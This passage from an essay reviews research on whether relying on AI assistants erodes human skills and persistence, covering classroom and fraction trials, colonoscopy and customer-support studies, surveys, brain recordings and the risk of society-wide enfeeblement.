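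Other results from education are just as mixed. In coding classes, *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) found that chatbots could help or harm learning, depending on how students used them. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes an analysis of millions of interactions with an online maths platform, in which many students seemed to finish their assignments faster and learn less from them. That analysis is observational, so other changes in who used the platform and how may explain the result.

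*When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human capability, describes two more trials with university students. Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that 194 physics students learned more, and in less time, from an AI tutor than from a classroom lesson when both were designed around active learning. Fan and colleagues (2025) had 117 students write an essay, some with ChatGPT and others with different kinds of help. ChatGPT raised essay scores, but the groups didn't differ significantly in how much they learned. Both trials measured learning straight after a lesson or a single task, so neither shows whether people lose what they already know.

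### Fractions and logic puzzles

Most adults who practise fractions are refreshing a skill they learned at school, unlike someone learning a new code library. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 adults in Britain work through ten fraction problems and then take a short test without AI. Some practised alone, while others had an assistant that gave guidance by default and a full answer only if asked.

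People who practised with the assistant got 62% of the test right, and people who practised alone got 65%. The difference wasn't significant, but the trial doesn't rule out serious harm, because the odds of a correct answer could plausibly have been anywhere from 58% lower to 51% higher with the assistant. Harm might also be more likely in everyday use than in the trial, where fewer than 40% of the people with an unmodified assistant ever asked it for a complete answer. In a similar experiment by Grace Liu and colleagues, 61% of participants said they used their assistant mainly to get answers.

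Maier and colleagues also tested a remedy. After each problem, some participants got metacognitive feedback, a short message describing how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their own practice. It roughly halved the odds of their asking for a full answer and raised the odds of getting a test question right by about half. The second result is significant only on a one-sided test, which the researchers had planned in advance. People who got the feedback alone scored 67%, about the same as those who had practised without AI, so the feedback may have prevented a loss but didn't make the assistant a better way to learn. Offering people more points for relying less on the assistant made no significant difference to their test results.

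*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 124 people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when some of them could buy hints. Each hint revealed the correct position of one object. Testing everyone at the start let the researchers see whether people got worse or just improved less. Nearly everyone improved. At the end the groups were equally accurate, but people who had been able to buy hints cheaply took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had hints. Those who had paid a higher price for hints took 87 seconds, so access alone didn't slow people down.

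These were short experiments on a skill people were still learning. They suggest that an assistant can slow learning, which is a much weaker claim than that it makes people lose skill they already had.

### People who already had the skill

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. Riva and colleagues summarise a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of doctors who perform colonoscopies. Before the doctors began using software that helps detect polyps, they found precancerous polyps in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After they began using it, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it.

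This study comes much closer than the others to what Carr fears. The doctors already had the skill, and both figures come from work without AI, so the study doesn't simply compare doctors with the tool to doctors without it. But it is an observational before-and-after comparison with no group of doctors who never adopted the software, which makes it hard to separate deskilling from other explanations. The later patients may have had fewer growths to find, especially if doctors tended to use the software for patients at higher risk. Staff or workloads may also have changed.

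Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may not have forgotten how to recognise a growth. They may instead have got used to the machine pointing growths out and watched the screen less closely without it, in which case they could perhaps return to normal after a week of working unaided. The result for the patient is the same either way, but the difference matters a great deal for Danaher's question, because a lapse of attention that can be fixed in a week is much easier to prepare for than the loss of a skill that took years to learn.

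Research on office workers is more encouraging. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested what to say. According to Riva and colleagues, the agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least skilled and least experienced resolved 30% more. When the system went down, the agents lost some of that gain, as one would expect without the tool, but they kept the rest, which suggests that they had learned something. This is plausible because the assistant had been trained on the conversations of the company's best agents, so newer staff saw good examples all day. But the most skilled agents gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly, and the study covers only one company.

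Learning from an assistant may also depend on knowing enough to see why its suggestions are good. Riva and colleagues describe a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers in which AI improved the drafting of junior lawyers more than that of senior ones. But on a later task without AI, the benefit was mostly among the senior lawyers. The juniors showed no detectable gain on average, though they hadn't got worse either.

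People can also learn an assistant's mistakes. In a medical-training experiment by Vicente and colleagues (2025), discussed by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, the AI was usually right but consistently wrong about one kind of case. When trainees later worked alone, those who had used the AI got that kind of case wrong 26% of the time, compared with 1% for those who hadn't. They did very slightly better on the other cases. The higher error rate doesn't fit any of the three explanations neatly, since the trainees had acquired a skill but part of it was wrong.

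### Asking for the answer

How often people consult an assistant seems to matter less than how much of the thinking they leave to it. In the logic-puzzle study, people who spent a larger share of their time working on a puzzle before asking for help improved modestly more, while the number of hints they bought didn't predict improvement. An extra minute of independent work in a twenty-minute session was associated with about 1.5% better accuracy and 2.5% faster answers later.

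Shen and Tamkin saw much larger differences when they watched recordings of their programmers. Those who had the assistant write all their code averaged 39% on the quiz. Those who repeatedly asked it to check and fix their work averaged 24% and were the slowest. Those who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, about the same as people without AI. The highest average, 86%, came from two people who let the assistant write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code. Delegating the work may therefore do little harm if the user studies it afterward, but two people are far too few to establish that.

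Contractor and Reyes found a similar division among their undergraduates. Students who used AI mainly for explanations still had higher test scores a week later, while those who had it write for them lost the improvement in their essays once they had to write alone. In the fractions trial, the odds of getting a test question right were 32% lower for every additional ten percentage points of problems on which people had requested a full answer.

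None of the researchers assigned people to these habits, so some of the pattern may reflect who asks for answers. In the fractions trial, less confident people asked for more answers. Maier and colleagues controlled for confidence but not for prior skill with fractions, and someone who can't add two fractions is likely both to request the answer and to fail the test. Their feedback experiment gives better evidence that the habit itself does harm, because they randomly chose who got the messages, and those people requested fewer answers and did better. But the messages also told people to keep an eye on their own understanding, which might have helped them whether or not they asked for fewer answers.

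## Does the decline spread beyond the task?

Carr could meet Danaher's test by showing that the decline is non-local, meaning that it extends beyond the task people hand over. The experiments on pupils, programmers and doctors can't settle this, because they mostly tested people on the same kind of work the software had helped with. To find out, researchers would need to test people on a different kind of work.

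### Distraction before AI

The best-known evidence when Danaher wrote was about distraction, not AI. In *Cognitive control in media multitaskers*, Ophir, Nass and Wagner (2009) used a questionnaire to find people who often use several media at once, such as texting while watching television, and compared them with people who seldom do. The heavy multitaskers did worse on laboratory tests that involved neither phones nor television. When they had to remember items on a screen and ignore others, their performance fell as the number of distractors grew, while the light multitaskers' did not. They were also slower at switching between two simple tasks. Across the seven main results, the average difference was nearly one standard deviation, which is very large, but each test involved only 30 or 40 people.

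Those results have not held up well. In *Cognitive control in media multitaskers* (2017), Wiradhany and Nieuwenstein repeated the tests in two new groups using the original software. If the effects were as large as Ophir and colleagues reported, about four in five of the 14 attempts to reproduce them should have succeeded, but only 5 did. They then pooled 39 results from all the studies they could find and got an average difference of 0.17 standard deviations. But the pool had many small studies with large effects and few small studies with none, which suggests that researchers had left some disappointing results unpublished. Two corrections for this reduced the estimate to 0.07 and 0.001.

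Reviews still find inconsistent results (Abrahamse, Parry and colleagues, 2026, *Media-Multitasking and Attentional Control*). Some studies link heavy media multitasking to slower task-switching, some to faster, and some find no link. Nearly all compare different people at a single moment, so even a reliable link could mean that distractible people multitask more. Abrahamse and colleagues also point out that an attention test partly measures how hard someone is trying that day, so the score may not reflect how well they could concentrate if they wanted to.

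This research is also of limited use to Carr because multitasking isn't delegation. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan the week's meals and then reads the answer is doing one thing at a time. Even a firm finding would support only his claim about the wider ecology of devices, and wouldn't show that handing over a task weakens anything.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tests the question more directly, using three randomised trials of AI assistance with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, people worked through fifteen fraction problems, the harder ones like (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve. The researchers had given the assistant each problem and its solution in advance, so a user could type "answer?" and get it. The sidebar then disappeared without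 warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The second trial repeated this with some improvements, and the third used reading-comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

Participants' pay didn't depend on their results, and they could skip any problem without penalty. Liu and colleagues therefore treat skipping as a sign of low persistence. The table shows how participants did on the last three problems, when nobody had help.

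| Trial | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The differences in solving are significant in all three trials. The differences in skipping are significant in the first and third, but the difference in the second could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

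The first trial probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with the assistant, because someone who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying the answers. The unassisted group therefore lost its weakest members while the assisted group kept them. In the second trial, Liu and colleagues screened people on three easy problems before anyone had help, and the two groups then lost similar shares, about 12% and 13%. They also gave the unassisted group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it when the other group lost the assistant, so that both groups saw the screen change. With these changes, the gap in solve rates was 6 percentage points instead of 17, and the smaller figure is the better estimate for fractions.

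The harm in the second trial was concentrated among people who said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, which might suggest that asking for answers caused the harm.

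But Liu and colleagues didn't assign people to these habits, and one of their results suggests that the groups differed from the start. The 37 people who had the assistant but said they hadn't used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group that never had one. Ignoring an assistant can't have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. Three easy problems were too few to reveal this. A similar difference could partly explain why people who asked for answers did poorly.

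### Is impatience a non-local decline?

In these experiments, persistence is the strongest candidate for a decline that spreads beyond the task. Someone who gives up sooner on anything difficult will learn less of everything, whichever task first made them impatient. Liu and colleagues suggest two ways an assistant could reduce persistence. An assistant that finishes a task in seconds may change how long people think the task should take, so working alone feels harder and asking for help becomes more attractive. People who never struggle with a problem may also never find out what they are capable of.

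The trials measured persistence only at the kind of problem people had just had help with. People who had help with fractions skipped fractions, and people who had help with reading skipped reading questions. The third trial shows that the effect isn't limited to arithmetic, but not that help with one kind of task makes people less persistent at another. To test that, researchers would have to give people an assistant for fractions and see whether they gave up sooner on reading questions. A general loss of persistence would be what Danaher asked Carr to show.

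The effect may not last, either. People had the assistant for about ten minutes and took the test immediately afterward. Riva and colleagues point out that a drop at that moment may reflect motivation or the need to adjust to new conditions. Someone who loses the assistant halfway through a dull task, and gets paid the same regardless, might just be annoyed. And if ten minutes can change a person's sense of how long fractions should take, an hour of ordinary work may change it back. Liu and colleagues say they can't tell whether the effects last for hours or days, or whether daily use strengthens or weakens them.

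### Surveys and brain recordings

Other researchers have studied general thinking directly, but with weaker methods. Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people and found that frequent AI users had lower critical-thinking scores. Riva and colleagues report that cognitive offloading, the use of external aids to reduce mental work, statistically accounted for the link. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the association was strongest among the youngest users.

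Critical thinking is general enough to matter for Danaher's test. But Gerlich surveyed people only once, so the results can't show whether AI use or weaker critical thinking came first. People who find critical thinking difficult or tedious have more reason to hand it to a chatbot, which would produce the same correlation even if the chatbot did them no harm. The finding that offloading mediates this correlation doesn't settle the question, because poor critical thinkers may offload more for the same reason.

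Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in themselves reported more. These self-reports describe how much people thought while using the AI and don't measure what they could do without it. Someone who doesn't check a calculator's multiplication because they trust it may still be able to multiply.

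The brain evidence has a similar weakness. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical brain activity in 54 adults as they wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or with no help. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up as three twenty-minute sessions over four months. The more outside help people had, the less connectivity the recordings showed between parts of the brain. In the first session, 83% of those using the language model couldn't accurately quote from the essay they had just finished.

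This shows that people are less engaged in writing an essay when software does much of it, which is unsurprising, but it doesn't show whether they become less able to write without the software. Testing for a lasting change would mean looking at people who had used the language model and then had to write without it, but only 18 volunteers returned for a session in which they switched conditions. Margondai and colleagues treat the study's findings as suggestive at most, and note that other researchers have since published a critique of its analysis and reporting.

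### Longer studies

The four-month study is long for this field, but its three short sessions add up to only an hour of writing. Most of the evidence in Riva and colleagues' review covers minutes to weeks. The three-month trial with patent lawyers comes closer to ordinary use, but it tested only one task at the end, so it can't show whether a change has spread to other tasks. Jolakoski and colleagues also find long-term evidence scarce, and call irreversible decline from AI a hypothesis.

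Satellite navigation is a better example of possible decline beyond the task. According to Margondai and colleagues, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) found that habitual users had worse spatial memory, and that it declined more steeply over three years. People use spatial memory for more than following a route, so this would be a modest kind of spread. But the finding is an association, and people whose sense of direction is failing have a good reason to use satellite navigation more.

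AI researchers have paid little attention to the problem. A keyword search reported in *Brainrot* found no papers on deskilling at the leading AI conferences it covered. In 2025, only 10 of roughly 18,000 papers there dealt with threats to cognition or mental health. Psychologists and doctors usually publish elsewhere, so the count is a better measure of the priorities of people who build AI than of how much research exists.

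### Abilities that resist change

There are also reasons to expect that the decline won't spread far. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, distinguish skills from basic cognitive abilities. Skills, such as arithmetic or flying an aeroplane, come from practice and fade without it. Basic abilities, such as working memory and selective attention, underlie all skills and are much harder to change. Years of research on brain training support this distinction. People who practise a memory game get better at that game but hardly improve at anything else. Cash and colleagues suggest that if even extensive, deliberate training barely improves basic abilities, offloading may not weaken them much either.

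The argument is sensible but indirect. An ability that is hard to raise could still be easy to lower, just as a healthy person can't become much healthier but can become ill. Cash and colleagues mention one exception, schooling, which does seem to produce modest gains in basic abilities. A child who used AI to avoid much of their schoolwork might miss some of those gains. Cash and colleagues leave open whether years of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, could have this effect.

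The evidence on earlier technologies is also encouraging. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, Hembree and Dessart (1986) with 79 studies and Ellington (2003) with 54, which found that using calculators in the classroom improved pupils' mathematical skills. They also cite Benge and Scullin (2025), who pooled 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults and found that those who used technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment.

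The calculator reviews are evidence against a simple form of Carr's argument, that handing any mental work to a machine must weaken the mind. But a calculator's user still has to decide what to calculate and why, whereas a chatbot can take over the whole problem. Benge and Scullin's result is harder to interpret. People whose memory is failing may give up computers because they can no longer manage them, which would make technology look protective. People who keep using computers also have to learn new devices and programs, which may be good mental exercise. Neither point would apply to someone who uses an assistant to avoid effort. The older adults in these studies also learned to think long before they had access to chatbots.

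However, Danaher's test doesn't require basic abilities to decline. Many capacities are learned, as long division is, but used in almost everything people do, such as building an argument or noticing an inconsistency. If one of these declined, people would do worse at many tasks even if their memory and attention were unchanged. Cash and colleagues list AI's effect on people's dispositions towards thinking as an open question, and persistence is probably one of those dispositions.

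Pilots may be an example of a decline that spreads. Margondai and colleagues describe research by Casner and others (2014), which found that cockpit automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. These abilities are broader than any single cockpit task. But cockpit computers also do much of the monitoring, so the pilots may have had several local declines at once rather than one that spread.

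### When everyone hands over the same task

Danaher applies his test to one person at a time. This misses enfeeblement, in which a society delegates so much to AI that it loses the ability to run its own affairs. This could happen even if every member of the society passed the test.

Danaher can safely let his budgeting skill go partly because other people still have it. If his bank's charts go wrong, he can ask a friend or pay an accountant. But if his friends all use the same charts, and young people stop training as accountants because there is no work for them, he has nobody to ask. None of them has made an unreasonable choice, since each relied on the others to keep up the skill. Decoupling would also be worse than it looks to any one person, because a widely used assistant fails for everyone at the same time.

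Some work supports the idea that AI's effects on individuals can differ from its effects on the group. Riva and colleagues describe a formal model in which accurate AI advice leads people to put less effort into learning, and under some conditions this erodes the general knowledge that everyone's decisions depend on. They call this a theoretical possibility. They also describe an experiment in which AI-generated ideas made individual stories more creative but more alike, though nobody in it lost an ability.

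Jolakoski and colleagues model how a decline could become a collapse. They divide intelligence into reasoning about new problems and accumulated knowledge. The level of each affects how fast both change, and AI can strengthen or weaken these effects. Normally the two settle at a stable level. But if AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge past a certain point, that stable level disappears, and a further small change could have a far larger effect than earlier ones. This result follows from the equations they chose and is not evidence that real people are near such a point.

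Liu and colleagues connect their trials to research on gradual risks from AI, citing Kulveit and colleagues (2025) on "gradual disempowerment" and Kasirzadeh (2025), who distinguishes accumulative risks from decisive ones. The concern is that many small mismatches between what people want and what AI-dependent institutions do could add up to a disaster without any single dramatic event. Liu and colleagues present their results as cognitive evidence for this hypothesis.

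People can lose power without losing ability. A town council might let software set its budget because the software is faster, even though every councillor could still do the job. If the councillors later wanted to take the budget back, they might find they no longer knew how. A loss of skill could therefore make disempowerment harder to reverse, even if it didn't cause it.

The three rates of skipped problems in Liu and colleagues' trials also give little support to the claim of enfeeblement. For the effect to amount to enfeeblement, it would have to last, grow with use, reach the abilities that public life depends on and affect most people, and institutions would have to do nothing about it. The trials test none of these conditions, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of how gradual risks would develop.

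Danaher's test covers only personal decisions, so it still needs an addition even if enfeeblement never happens. A society needs enough people who can budget, fly a plane or read a scan, even if not everyone can. Individuals can't tell whether there are enough by examining their own decline, so professions, schools and governments, which Danaher left out, have to check.
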